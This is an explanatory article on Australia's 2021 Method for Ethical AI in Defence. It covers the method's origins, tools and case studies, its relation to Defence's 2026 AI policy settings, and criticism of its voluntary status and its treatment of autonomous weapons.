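# Adoption and criticism of Australia's 2021 Method for Ethical AI in Defence

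## What is the 2021 method, and what authority did it have?

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, by Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), is an Australian technical report on managing the ethical risks of military artificial intelligence (AI). It grew out of a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019. It offers the people who build or buy such systems five broad questions and three tools: a checklist, a table for recording risks, and a plan that contractors would write for riskier programs. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) released it on 16 February 2021. Citations dated 2020 and 2021 refer to the same document, because its copyright line is dated 2020 and its document control page is dated January 2021.

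The report's cover carries a notice that it "does not represent an official position of Defence", meaning the Department of Defence and the Australian Defence Force (ADF) together. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) still applied the method to a system called Athena AI in *A method for ethical AI in Defence*, a case study with the same title as the report. In March 2026, Defence published AI policy settings of its own.

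### Who made it

Three bodies planned the workshop together. DSTG is the research arm of the Australian Department of Defence, which describes it as the country's second-largest national science agency. According to the *Defence Science and Technology Group* entry in the Australian Government's official directory, the group provides scientific advice and technology solutions and has no statute of its own. A DSTG technical report is advice, and publication alone does not make it binding on a project office or a commander.

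Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) was the first Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a scheme that joins Defence with companies and universities. *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (Australian Department of Defence, 2017) put its funding at $50 million over seven years and named BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the company DefendTex and the Department, through DSTG, as founding members. The remaining partner, Plan Jericho, was a Royal Australian Air Force innovation program. Its original task was to integrate the fifth-generation equipment that entered service in 2015 (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). By the year of the workshop, its remit had moved towards "augmented intelligence" (Australian Department of Defence, *Defence engages nanotech revolutionise sensing capability*, 2019).

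The idea for the workshop came from Jericho, whose staff started work on it in 2018. Kate Devitt, who worked for both DSTG and TAS, recruited the academics and scientists, and Wing Commander Michael Gan of Jericho organised the Defence participants. They wrote the report with Jason Scholz, the chief executive of TAS, and Robert Bolia of DSTG, so every author worked for one of the three sponsors.

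### From 84 hypotheses to 20 topics

The workshop ran from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants included members of the armed services, Defence's lawyers, and representatives of Boeing, Thales, several universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The organisers deliberately did not define AI. Instead, they set up eight tables, each for one context of use, and took most of the contexts from the ADF's list of warfighting functions. They chose contexts ranging from the use of force to personnel management and office paperwork, partly to keep the discussion from narrowing to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

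Oddly, Devitt and colleagues left out the command function because it overlapped with all the others and might confuse civilians, even though they conceded there was "significant evidence" that AI will affect command more than anything else. Command does return later as a topic. Australian Defence Magazine's *Ethical AI report released from DST Group* describes the discussion in a group on health monitoring, which its writer sat with. One example was a monitoring system that detects a deployed soldier's pregnancy before the soldier knows, which raises the question of who should be told and when.

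Participants typed their ideas into BetterBeliefs, an online platform that works somewhat like Reddit. Each entry was a hypothesis, a simple proposition that a reasonable person could accept or reject, preferably containing a word like "ought" or "never". Other users voted it up or down, attached evidence from the web for or against it, and rated the quality of each other's evidence. The evidence ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers. The platform stayed open until 31 August, and 56 of the 104 attendees used it. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes.

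To count towards the report, a hypothesis had to pass four thresholds:

- a "weight of evidence" score above 7, where refuting evidence cancels supporting evidence and better-rated evidence counts for more;
- a "degree of belief" above 0.8, meaning that more than 80% of the users who voted on it agreed;
- more than two pieces of evidence;
- more than 11 contributors.

The evidence count was fairly easy to meet, since the average hypothesis attracted 2.7 pieces. The two scores had more effect on which hypotheses passed, and they favoured agreement. A contentious hypothesis with good evidence on both sides ends up with a weight near zero and fails, however much work people put into it. That is a reasonable way to find common ground in three days, but it left the sharpest disagreements for further study, and in the ethics of war those may well be the questions on which a project manager most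 needs help. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They call the data patchy, regret that the platform did not capture what the speakers said, and recommend more workshops.

After the workshop, the organisers consulted people in DSTG, the ADF and TAS, looked at existing ethical frameworks, and combined what they found with the hypotheses that passed to produce 20 topics. They do not trace each topic back to particular hypotheses or vote counts, so readers can see that the topics had support among participants but not how far the later consultation reshaped them.

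Devitt had also co-designed BetterBeliefs as a university researcher and was chief executive of the company that licensed it. In an appendix, Devitt declares this interest and states that DSTG had approved the platform's use, that the sponsors paid nothing for the trial, and that participants knew of the connection. The interest bears on the choice of platform. Nothing in the declaration suggests that it affected which hypotheses did well, but the free trial gave the product public exposure to a large potential customer.

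### Five facets

Devitt and colleagues grouped the topics under five "facets", or areas of inquiry, and attached a question to each.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command; education |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; test and evaluation |
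| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability; explainability |

Under the topic of command, participants asked who is really in charge when software shapes a decision: the coder, the buyer, the officer who deployed it, or the person who relied on it. They worried that blame would fall on the nearest human operator when the fault lay in the wider system, an effect that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

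The confidence topic concerns systems that attach a percentage to their advice. A classifier may label an object a truck with 65% confidence even though its training data never included the object's actual class. Participants wanted systems to report this second kind of uncertainty too. The "data subjects" topic concerns Defence's own staff. If an anonymous workplace survey were joined to demographic records, an AI system could identify who wrote a particular comment.

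"Authority pathway" covers AI that helps a commander at the moment of decision. The example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. A decision aid might have shown the captain the conflicting evidence, but Devitt and colleagues add that this would have helped only if he could absorb the information in the time available.

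The governance and trust facets together contain 14 of the 20 topics, while the law facet contains only two. Both law topics are about good that AI might do, such as recognising a red cross on a hospital roof. The legal limits on AI appear only in the introduction to the law facet, which briefly surveys the law of armed conflict and the Australian statutes that might apply.

### Why questions and not principles

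Many lists of ethical principles for AI existed by 2019, and participants in one workshop session looked for evidence against them. They concluded that the lists differed in kind and in justification, sometimes contradicted each other, and had little effect without a method and some governance to support them. Civilian lists also did not cover soldiers' duties to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep incidental harm proportionate to military advantage, which have no direct equivalent outside war. Devitt and colleagues therefore offered questions that a project team would have to answer for its own system, instead of proposing a single set of principles.

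Questions have the advantage of applying to very different systems. "How is AI controlled?" makes sense for both a missile and a payroll system, whereas a principle specific enough to guide the first would be useless for the second. The drawback is that a team can answer a question badly without violating it, and the report mostly leaves others to decide what counts as a good answer. On traceability, for instance, the organisations that certify or acquire a system decide how much explanation is enough.

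### The three tools

The tools are where the questions are supposed to turn into paperwork. The simplest is the checklist, which Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a two-page summary for project managers, reproduces in full. It has six parts. The team:

1. describes the military context in which the AI will work;
2. explains the types of decision it supports, from a one-off choice about using a weapon to the months-long running of a supply chain;
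3. explains how it fits with human operators, so that decisions stay effective and ethical, and what protects it against misuse;
4. explains which ethical framework or frameworks apply;
5. employs experts to guide development, for example in military ethics, law, human factors and data science;
6. uses suitable verification and validation techniques to reduce risk.

Four of the six steps ask for a description and two ask for action. No step names a result that should stop a project.

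The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is a table with a row for each project activity and eight columns: activity, ethical issue, risk, actions, timeline, outcome, person responsible, and status. Devitt and colleagues fill in one row as an example, in which the issue is unjust bias in the algorithm. The risk is "High", the action is to evaluate and remove the bias, the timeline is the first two quarters, "Stakeholder #1" is responsible, and the work is 50% complete.

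The matrix requires a team to name a person responsible for each problem and a date for dealing with it, which most statements of principle do not. But in the risk column, the team is told to record the risk "to the project objectives" of ignoring the issue, and the outcome in the sample row is a lower risk to the project, for example through more "stakeholder buy-in". The matrix has no column for the people a biased system might harm, so although a conscientious team would no doubt consider them, the form does not require it to.

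The third tool is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), which a contractor would write for larger programs whose ethical risk is "above a certain threshold", though the report never sets one. The report contains a draft data item description, which specifies what the plan must contain. Much of this description restates the checklist as obligations, so the plan "shall" describe the context, the decisions, the human operators, the safeguards against misuse, the frameworks and the experts. It also requires the contractor to name the design milestones at which legal and ethical tests will take place, explain how it will supervise subcontractors, and describe its methods for answering all five facet questions. Defence would use the plan to follow progress, assess risk and prepare its own work, including Article 36 reviews.

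An Article 36 review is a legal check on new weapons, required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to ICRC guidance, this duty extends to off-the-shelf weapons, modified weapons and how forces plan to use them. The state must assess normal or expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse. The method's checklist is broader because it directly addresses misuse and also covers software that is not a weapon.

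The two differ most in force. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are party to the protocol, although fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. Australia is one of them, and *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes a commitment to review all new means and methods of warfare. A LEAPP could inform such a review but not replace it. Buchan argues that reviewers of AI weapons must understand how developers trained and tested the system, and may have to consult the company. A LEAPP might be quite useful to them because it would record roughly that information early.

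### What standing it had

In announcing the report, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) presented the findings as support for "the potential development of Defence policy, doctrine, research and project management". Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then Head of Air Force Capability, called the paper useful and said that applying its tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft meant to team with crewed ones, would help Defence explore autonomy. Her encouragement, with the Air Force among the sponsors, gave the method some weight inside Defence but was not an instruction to use it.

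Besides the notice on the report's cover, Devitt and colleagues write that the report conveys the views of participants "for further consideration" and does not represent the views of the Australian Government, and the two-page summary repeats this. Devitt and colleagues describe all three tools as "currently under internal review". In the week of the release, iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported that Defence projects "could soon be subject to" the checklist.

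The LEAPP was the least settled of the three. Defence and industry were to comment on the draft before anyone considered it for contracts, and a note at the top says it "is not an official Defence document". The only entry under the heading for documents that form part of the requirement is "XXXX Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", where "XXXX" is a placeholder. Whoever drafted the form evidently expected Defence to have an official ethical framework for contractors to follow, but had none to cite.

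Some later readers have treated the report as a statement of ethics principles, although DSTG had published a workshop report that set out to avoid proposing any. In 2024 Taddeo and colleagues, writing about how to put AI ethics principles into practice in defence, cited it as evidence that Australia's national defence institution had, like its British and American counterparts, "issued AI ethics principles".

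## Where was the method used, and did it become Defence policy?

Two published accounts describe applying the method to a particular system, and people who wrote the method worked on both. One concerns Athena AI, a product that armed forces have since bought. The other is a DSTG study of a command and control system that does not exist yet. Defence's 2026 policy addresses many of the same issues as the method but does not mention it.

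### Athena AI

Athena AI is targeting software that identifies what an operator should not attack. It alerts the operator when it detects non-combatants, protected symbols, or signs of surrender or injury. Roberson and colleagues illustrate the need for it with the example of a vehicle driving through a city. Anyone planning to strike the vehicle has to consider where the weapon will land and how it will affect the vehicle and the people and buildings nearby, all of which changes as the vehicle moves. The software does some of this work, but the operator still makes the decision.

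According to Defence Connect, TAS and the Queensland government paid for the project, a joint venture between Skyborne Technologies and Cyborg Dynamics. From the project's start in 2018, the team treated "improved ethical decision making" as a core technical performance indicator.

A former ADF legal officer began by writing scenarios in which someone must make a hard decision on limited intelligence. Academics, Defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios, and the team used them to sketch the user interface and work out which rules the software would need. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then joined the team in a series of workshops to discuss how AI might support the law of armed conflict and a force's rules of engagement, and what that might look like in code. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six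 months in light of the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts.

For the data, the team used the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute. Engineers and military staff used it to consider what would happen if the training data were biased or the system mislabelled something, and whom the system's results might affect. The method's own risk matrix has no column for that last question. The team added the risks it identified to the project's ethical risk matrix. At every project milestone, the team checks whether it has dealt with each risk, designed it away or still needs to watch it.

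Some of this visibly affected the product. Engineers can trace each neural network back to its training data and test results, and the operator can see the AI's confidence level and the estimated probability of blast damage. It is hard to say whether the team would have built these features anyway.

Athena AI is a weak test of the method, though, mainly because its ethics work started in 2018 and most of the workshops took place in 2019, before DSTG released the method in February 2021. Roberson and colleagues say that some of the project's techniques became tools in the method, so those tools could be expected to suit it. Their account mentions the risk matrix but not the method's other two tools, the checklist and the LEAPP.

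Five of the six people who wrote the article also worked for organisations involved in the project. Stephen Bornstein worked for Athena AI, the developer, and four others worked for TAS, which had funded the work. Two of those four, Kate Devitt and Jason Scholz, had written the method. The six call their article a short reflection. It gives no error rates and no comparison with operators working without the software, and it leaves the robust review of the design to later testing, some of it by a DSTG team. It also does not report the outcome of an Article 36 review, although Athena AI prepared for one with International Weapons Review. The Queensland Government lists both companies among TAS's participants.

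Roberson and colleagues say the project's reputation for ethical care helped the business grow. Defence Connect reported that by about 2024 the product had attracted several million dollars in further investment and military purchase orders in Australia and allied countries. Armed forces that buy Athena AI get software developed with some of these techniques, but the purchase does not commit them to using the method for anything else.

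### The command and control study

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) describe their work in *Case Study* as "the first formal application" of the method. They applied it to an imagined system that would let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. DSTG published the work as technical report DSTG-TR-3847, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Australian National University collaborated on it.

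The researchers based it on Allied IMPACT, a research testbed that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built together. An operator calls a "play", such as "search an area", and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. Other modules check the plan against airspace rules or take the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released. In a 2018 exercise, one person managed 17 vehicles. Since each usually needs a crew of about four, Gaetjens and colleagues estimate that the operator could replace upwards of 68 people. (The figure is 86 in Defence Science and Technology Group's *Ethical AI within Defence* (2022), a news item about the study, which looks like a slip.)

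Allied IMPACT was a demonstration that its builders never meant to deploy, so the researchers imagined a more mature successor. It would track the operator's voice and eye movements for signs of overload, then hold back information or pass tasks to someone else. It might also take over the work of the person who watches the vehicles' sensor feeds.

The study was small, with one full-time worker from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021, two days before the method's public release. The evidence came from documents, a demonstration near Adelaide and interviews with six specialists, two of whom, Devitt and Christopher Shanahan, were also co-authors. The researchers adapted parts of the checklist but did not use the risk matrix or the LEAPP. They went through all 20 topics, then wrote seven fictional scenarios to explore the worst risks, but did not test the scenarios on anyone.

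Even so, the topics prompted some good questions. If an operator can choose only from a menu of plays, sees a better course of action that is not on it, and the mission goes badly, is the operator accountable? If the system hides information to help a stressed operator concentrate, and a hidden item turns out to be vital, who is accountable? Gaetjens and colleagues placed both problems under "effectiveness", which sounds like the least related to ethics of the 20 topics. They concluded that the fastest or most accurate algorithm is not always the one that best helps a person decide.

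They made three recommendations to Defence as a whole:

- develop an accountability framework that settles when operators and commanders answer for decisions made by or with AI;
- review education and training, so that people understand the systems they will answer for and designers understand ethical risk;
- adopt a policy on collecting and using data for AI.

The executive summary's claim that the study "identifies critical policy gaps" in these areas is stronger than the evidence allows. The researchers concede in the body of the study that they lacked the resources to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, and that some of those policies might already cover these issues.

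They called the method "comprehensive and effective", although this was partly self-assessment because Devitt was among the authors. They asked for a glossary, because the method uses contested words and gives some of them, such as "governance" and "accountability", unusual meanings. They also wanted a guidebook for each tool, with worked examples, and a way to rank the topics, perhaps by scoring each from 1 to 3 for the system at hand, so that a team short of time could start with the serious risks. Because the facets and the tools were only loosely connected, they suggested reducing each topic to three or four questions that would feed into the checklist.

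These complaints come from someone who had tried to use the method. They suggest that in early 2021 a project manager without an ethicist at hand would have struggled to apply it from the report alone. In an appendix, Gaetjens and colleagues make a more substantive criticism. The method's accountability topic is about keeping records of decisions, and they wanted it to cover who answers for the outcome as well.

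### The TAS toolkit and the LEAPP

TAS later produced a "Responsible AI for Defence toolkit" to help people identify and manage the legal, regulatory and ethical considerations of autonomous systems, according to a largely promotional Defence Connect profile of TAS from about 2024. The profile presents the toolkit as an optional resource and doesn't mention a connection to the method, though one seems likely because TAS co-sponsored the method and the two have very similar purposes.

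By then, Glen Schafer, the chief executive of TAS, was already calling such products its "legacy". In an early description of the research centre scheme, the Defence Science and Technology Group said the rules allowed a centre one extension of up to three years. Without an extension, the seven-year term of TAS would have ended around 2025, and it is not clear whether Defence granted one. Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026) reports on a new scheme for research partnerships, whose first centre will study operational energy, and does not mention TAS. It is also unclear who now maintains the toolkit, if anyone does.

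The LEAPP would have been the most direct route from the method into everyday practice, because a contract can oblige a company to write one. In 2021, Devitt and Copeland proposed that Defence tell companies its legal and ethical requirements before procurement begins, so that developers could design risks out early. They thought Defence could use the LEAPP when deciding what to buy, and that the method could "readily integrate" into its existing process for managing products. These were proposals rather than reports of Defence practice. No published contract is known to require a LEAPP, and nothing else in the public record suggests that Defence required one. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because much defence contract paperwork never becomes public. Roberson and colleagues thought that responsible innovation in defence would need mandates, for instance in acquisition and testing.

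### What the 2026 Policy Settings require

Devitt and Copeland noted that, in late 2021, Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework specific to Defence. The Australian Department of Defence released one, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), more than four years later, in March 2026. The document has a 2025 copyright line, but Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered it on 19 March 2026.

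The 2026 Policy Settings apply to the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency. They cover AI for both warfighting and office work, from research through to decommissioning. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, follows its own ethical framework instead. Defence uses the definition of AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2023.

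Defence has to meet three requirements. Its use of AI must be lawful, it must follow five principles, and it must have controls in proportion to the risk. The principles are that:

- Defence staff exercise informed judgement, and an identifiable official answers for every outcome;
- designers make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they can reasonably anticipate;
- people can trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs;
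- staff consider the likely and potential effects on humans at every level of involvement;
- systems work reliably in well-defined uses, resist interference and have provisions for failure.

The most concrete part is the role of the Accountable Officer, the official answerable for an AI capability at its current stage of life. This might be a capability manager while Defence is acquiring a system and someone else once it enters service. Before handing over, the officer must document the system's risks, limitations and controls, formally accept them and explain them to the successor. Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The officer must also ensure that the system has a suitable "control model", or arrangement for human supervision, and that users have training to match the risk. If AI is part of a weapon, staff must seek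 legal advice as early as possible on whether and when it needs an Article 36 review.

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which Defence set up to govern, manage and accelerate its use of AI, is largely responsible for putting this into practice. The centre's jobs include developing ways to monitor compliance.

### Similar contents, different sources

The method and the settings overlap on most subjects, but they differ in form.

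| Subject | The method | 2026 Policy Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A question about who is responsible, with topics on command and education | A named official at each stage and a documented handover |
| Control | A question about control, with seven topics | A control model to suit each system, and controls in proportion to risk |
| Reliability | Topics on safety, resilience, and test and evaluation | A duty to perform reliably and to provide for failure |
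| Law | Two topics on good that AI might do, and a LEAPP to inform Article 36 reviews | Compliance with domestic and international law, and early legal advice on weapons |
| Records | Topics on explainability and accountability | Traceable links between inputs and outputs, and documented risks |
| Practical tools | Checklist, risk matrix and LEAPP | No templates |

The settings do not cover some of the method's topics, including de-escalation, supply chains and sovereign capability. They turn many of the method's questions into instructions containing the word "must".

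The closest match is between the Accountable Officer and the accountability framework that Gaetjens and colleagues recommended in 2022. They asked who is accountable for a decision that a machine makes by itself, and whether engineers and designers should share the responsibility. The settings answer both questions, at least for Defence's own staff, by making one official accountable for the capability and every other official accountable for their own contribution. Gaetjens and colleagues also asked which decisions a machine may acceptably make by itself, and how much an officer needs to know about a recommendation to be fairly held accountable for following it. The settings contain little on these two questions beyond general requirements for suitable controls, training and explainability.

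The idea has another documented source, so this does not establish that Defence acted on the study. Australia's civilian AI ethics framework of 2019 includes a principle, reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, that the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life should be identifiable and accountable. This principle is very close to the Accountable Officer arrangement. The Australian Department of Defence describes its own five principles as "informed by and aligned with" the government's 2024 policy on responsible AI and the values in the 2019 framework. It also says that the settings implement Australia's commitments under three international statements on military AI from 2023 and 2024.

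The method is not among these sources or in the list of related documents at the end. It is also absent from the parliamentary committee's November 2024 account of what was informing the policy, which Defence was still developing. Defence had told the committee that it was drawing on the 2019 framework, the Australian Signals Directorate's ethics policy, and the policies of partners including Britain and the United States.

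Similarity alone cannot prove influence here, because the two documents were linked to some of the same earlier work. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* compared its workshop findings with the same 2019 framework, and by the mid-2020s the main ideas were circulating widely. In October 2025, for example, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) publicised *Responsible by Design*, an international commission's report that an Australian Army officer had helped shape. Like the method, the report called for legal and ethical compliance to be built into AI from the earliest stage of development and maintained throughout the system's life. This was the report's central idea.

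The missing citation does not prove much either. The list of related documents contains only government policies, strategies and standards and international statements, so a technical report with a disclaimer on its cover would have been out of place there even if the drafters had found it useful. The committee introduced its own list with the word "including", so that list may not be complete. Since DSTG is part of the department that issued the settings, its research could easily have reached the drafters without being cited. Drafting papers, or an account from someone who worked on the text, would be better evidence than further comparison of wording.

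Defence adopted the 2026 Policy Settings as its policy, but it has not publicly stated that it adopted the method.

### Since March 2026

The settings include little detail on how staff should carry them out. Defence undertakes to adjust its existing governance and controls, or create new ones "as needed", so something like the method's checklist or a LEAPP could return as an official form. No public implementing guidance is known so far, though Defence may well have issued internal instructions. In April 2026, the only resource on the Australian Department of Defence's AI page was the settings themselves.

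Officials have described some of the practice in general terms. In August 2026, Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* introduced a podcast interview with Paul Robards, Defence's chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, who heads a division covering space, intelligence, national security and cyber. According to the introduction, officers remain personally accountable for all decisions, and AI presents them with options that they can trace back to the source data. Experimental systems run on test ranges with physical limiters, and office systems stay in isolated "sandboxes" until Defence has vetted them. This fits the settings, but the introduction mentions no new guidance.

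Researchers are making more detailed proposals. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic edited *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* about building assurance into military AI from design to deployment. In it, Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin write about responsible procurement, and Damian Copeland, who promoted the LEAPP with Devitt in 2021, writes about the role of Article 36 reviews. Like the method in 2021, these articles are research that Defence is free to use or ignore.

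## What do critics say about its voluntary status and its treatment of autonomous weapons?

Few critics outside the group that made the method have written about it directly. Three researchers based in Britain examined it most closely and found its guidance too vague to act on. Most other criticism is about Australian policy: the lack of binding rules for military AI, the government's opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons and, since March 2026, the Policy Settings. Much of this criticism also applies to the method, even where critics don't mention it.

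### Voluntary status

Devitt and Copeland wanted a binding policy early on, but they were hardly opponents of the method, which Devitt had co-written. They found that Defence had no AI framework of its own and argued for one built into acquisition and informed by industry advice.

Acquisition is a sensible place for such a framework because the government already makes a decision between each of the four phases a capability goes through: strategy and concepts, risk mitigation and requirement setting, acquisition, and service and disposal. As long as the tools are optional, a team under pressure can drop them without consequence. If a project had to produce a LEAPP before one of those government decisions, skipping the ethics work would delay the purchase.

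Australia's 2019 civilian AI ethics principles are also voluntary, and Devitt and Copeland report similar doubts about their value without policy and accountability mechanisms behind them. Even police use of facial recognition had not gone through ethical review. New South Wales, by contrast, made ethical risk assessment mandatory for AI projects.

The method won some attention although it was not compulsory. Devitt and Copeland cite Athena AI as evidence that industry had adopted it. They also mention a trial under the Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia shares defence research with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They quote the analyst Zoe Stanley-Lockman, who wrote in 2021 that, even as an opinion, the method was "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies". Her praise does not show how many project teams followed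 it.

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) are more critical in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, where they review the method alongside two sets of guidance from the US Department of Defense. They say the method does not explain how a team gets from a facet such as "trust" to a specific requirement for its own system, and that it leaves out the wider governance that would make the results repeatable. They conclude that it "falls short" of the specific guidance that accountable decision-makers need.

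Suppose a decision aid performs better with a model that is harder to explain. The method lists both effectiveness and transparency under its governance facet but doesn't rank them. Two teams could therefore answer the same questions about the same system, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to have followed the method.

Blanchard and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of software engineering students and professional developers, in which reading a code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to their survey answers. This is only indirect evidence about the method, which also asks teams to fill in forms and name responsible people.

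Blanchard and colleagues' article uses the phrase "an unbinding framework", taken from a 2020 article by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, to describe how engineers may come to see AI ethics principles that arrive without guidance, as an add-on from outsiders. They are not discussing whether the method should be compulsory. Making it compulsory would not meet their objection, because its questions would still be vague even if a contract required answers to them.

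There is a reasonable case for keeping the method loose, at least for early research, because a laboratory team may not yet know who will use its system or for what. Detailed rules would then be guesswork. Blanchard and colleagues themselves describe a trade-off between detailed guidance, which suits one case well, and general guidance, which supports consistent decisions across many. They leave the hard choices to each defence organisation, and the people who wrote the method had no authority to make them for Defence.

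The case for voluntary use weakens as a system approaches service, because its users and purpose are then known and a mistake could kill someone. Riskier programs would face more demands under the LEAPP, but it has no threshold for deciding which programs those are.

### Autonomous weapons in the method

The method covers autonomous weapons but contains little that is specific to them. Devitt and colleagues list them as an example under "force application", one of the workshop's eight contexts. Under "force protection" they list close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. The organisers wanted the contexts to show, among other things, whether different uses of AI deserve different ethical treatment, but the method's tools make few such distinctions. An autonomous weapon gets the same six-part checklist as a chatbot that answers questions about office policy,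 and only the LEAPP might distinguish between them.

On control, Devitt and colleagues reproduce Australia's "system of control", which the government presented in 2019 at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It has nine stages:

1. legal and policy framework
2. design and development
3. testing, evaluation and review
4. acceptance, training and certification
5. pre-deployment selection
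6. weapon use parameters
7. pre-deployment certification and training
8. strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. after-action evaluation

The idea is that people control a weapon throughout its life, not only at the moment of firing. This has some merit, because a commander who decides where and for how long a weapon may operate can have more influence on the outcome than an operator with two seconds to press a button. But the list does not require a person to approve any particular attack, nor does it specify how much control each stage must provide. Devitt and colleagues name the stages without explaining what happens at each one.

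The method sets no prohibition on any type of weapon and no minimum level of human control. Several passages come close to the subject:

- Devitt and colleagues quote General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, who said that human discretion matters "at some point" but that the point will vary.
- Workshop participants thought full autonomy would need a level of reliability that engineers had not yet achieved. This is an observation about the technology of 2019, and it would lapse as the technology improved.
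- Devitt and colleagues warn that a human final decision-maker may not be enough to manage the risks of a complex system. In some cases, such as countermeasures that must act faster than human reflexes, they think adding a human will not improve the decision.
- An appendix on types of decision gives the example of crewed and autonomous systems deciding together how to engage a hostile target. It files this under "consensus decisions", in the same list as a jury's verdict and a resolution of the UN Security Council, with no comment on whether the machines should have a say.

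The closest the method comes to limiting autonomous weapons is "MinAI", or minimally-just AI, which Jason Scholz, one of the method's authors, proposed with Jai Galliott in 2018. A weapon with MinAI would recognise certain things it must never hit, such as a building marked with a red cross, and divert or abort the strike. Devitt and colleagues suggest that it could also stop a surface-to-air missile from hitting an airliner, as happened to flight MH17. MinAI would limit what a weapon may attack but not settle how much a human must control it. The method describes MinAI as something AI could do, but does not require anyone to build it.

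The method does not help a project team working on a weapon determine which decisions machines can make and which humans must make. The Air Force, one of the method's sponsors, had committed in 2019 to keep evaluating that question, according to Devitt and Copeland.

A research agency could not ban a weapon or commit Australia to a standard that its diplomats were resisting in Geneva. The workshop's voting rules favoured agreement, so they may also have excluded any proposal for a ban. But Devitt and colleagues could have recorded the disagreement about a ban. A reader new to the subject would not learn from the method how contested the question is.

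### Is existing law enough?

The Australian government has argued that a specific ban on autonomous weapons is unnecessary "at this time" if states uphold existing international law. Devitt and Copeland trace the argument through two papers that Australia submitted to the Geneva talks. The first, in 2018, explained how Australia conducts Article 36 reviews, and the second set out the system of control. A 2020 ADF concept document took the same view and extended it to future autonomous weapons.

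The law of armed conflict, including its duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, already applies to every weapon. Devitt and Copeland add that users must be reasonably confident how an autonomous weapon will behave before they deploy it. On this reading, using a weapon too unpredictable to trust is already unlawful, and no new treaty is needed to prohibit it.

Much then depends on whether reviewers can find out how a weapon will behave, and the method contains evidence against the government's case on this point. Traditional testing defines the right response to every condition that engineers expect, but Devitt and colleagues point out that for AI this list would be far too long to write out. They expect testing to offer only limited guarantees for systems that adapt in unforeseen situations. Their example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being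 given the rules. They write that such AI will be "challenging to test and evaluate" under existing Article 36 arrangements.

This doesn't defeat the government's argument, because a reviewer who cannot establish how a weapon behaves can refuse to approve it. But the safeguard then depends on officials being willing to refuse, and most of the review process is not public.

In 2015, well before the method existed, a Senate committee wrote in a report on unmanned platforms, which Devitt and Copeland quote, that it was "not convinced" that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons. It thought a separate arms control regime might be necessary, and recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate such weapons.

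The Australian Department of Defence notes that Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade has since considered AI and autonomous weapons in its inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report. The committee made autonomous systems, AI and their integration into the ADF a key theme of the following year's inquiry. Both inquiries examine Defence's policy and performance generally, and neither is a review of the method.

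Australia's diplomatic position seems to have changed little. In 2026, The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, published an article on how commanders should handle targets that AI recommends. According to the article, 42 states supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the Geneva talks in September 2025, but Australia did not join them. The article describes Australia's position as "permissive in form and AUKUS-aligned in substance", referring to its security partnership with Britain and the United States. *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, published in The Conversation in March 2026, described the international discussions on autonomous weapons as deadlocked.

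Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition have long campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their demand is a criticism of governments that resist one, including Australia's, regardless of what the method contains.

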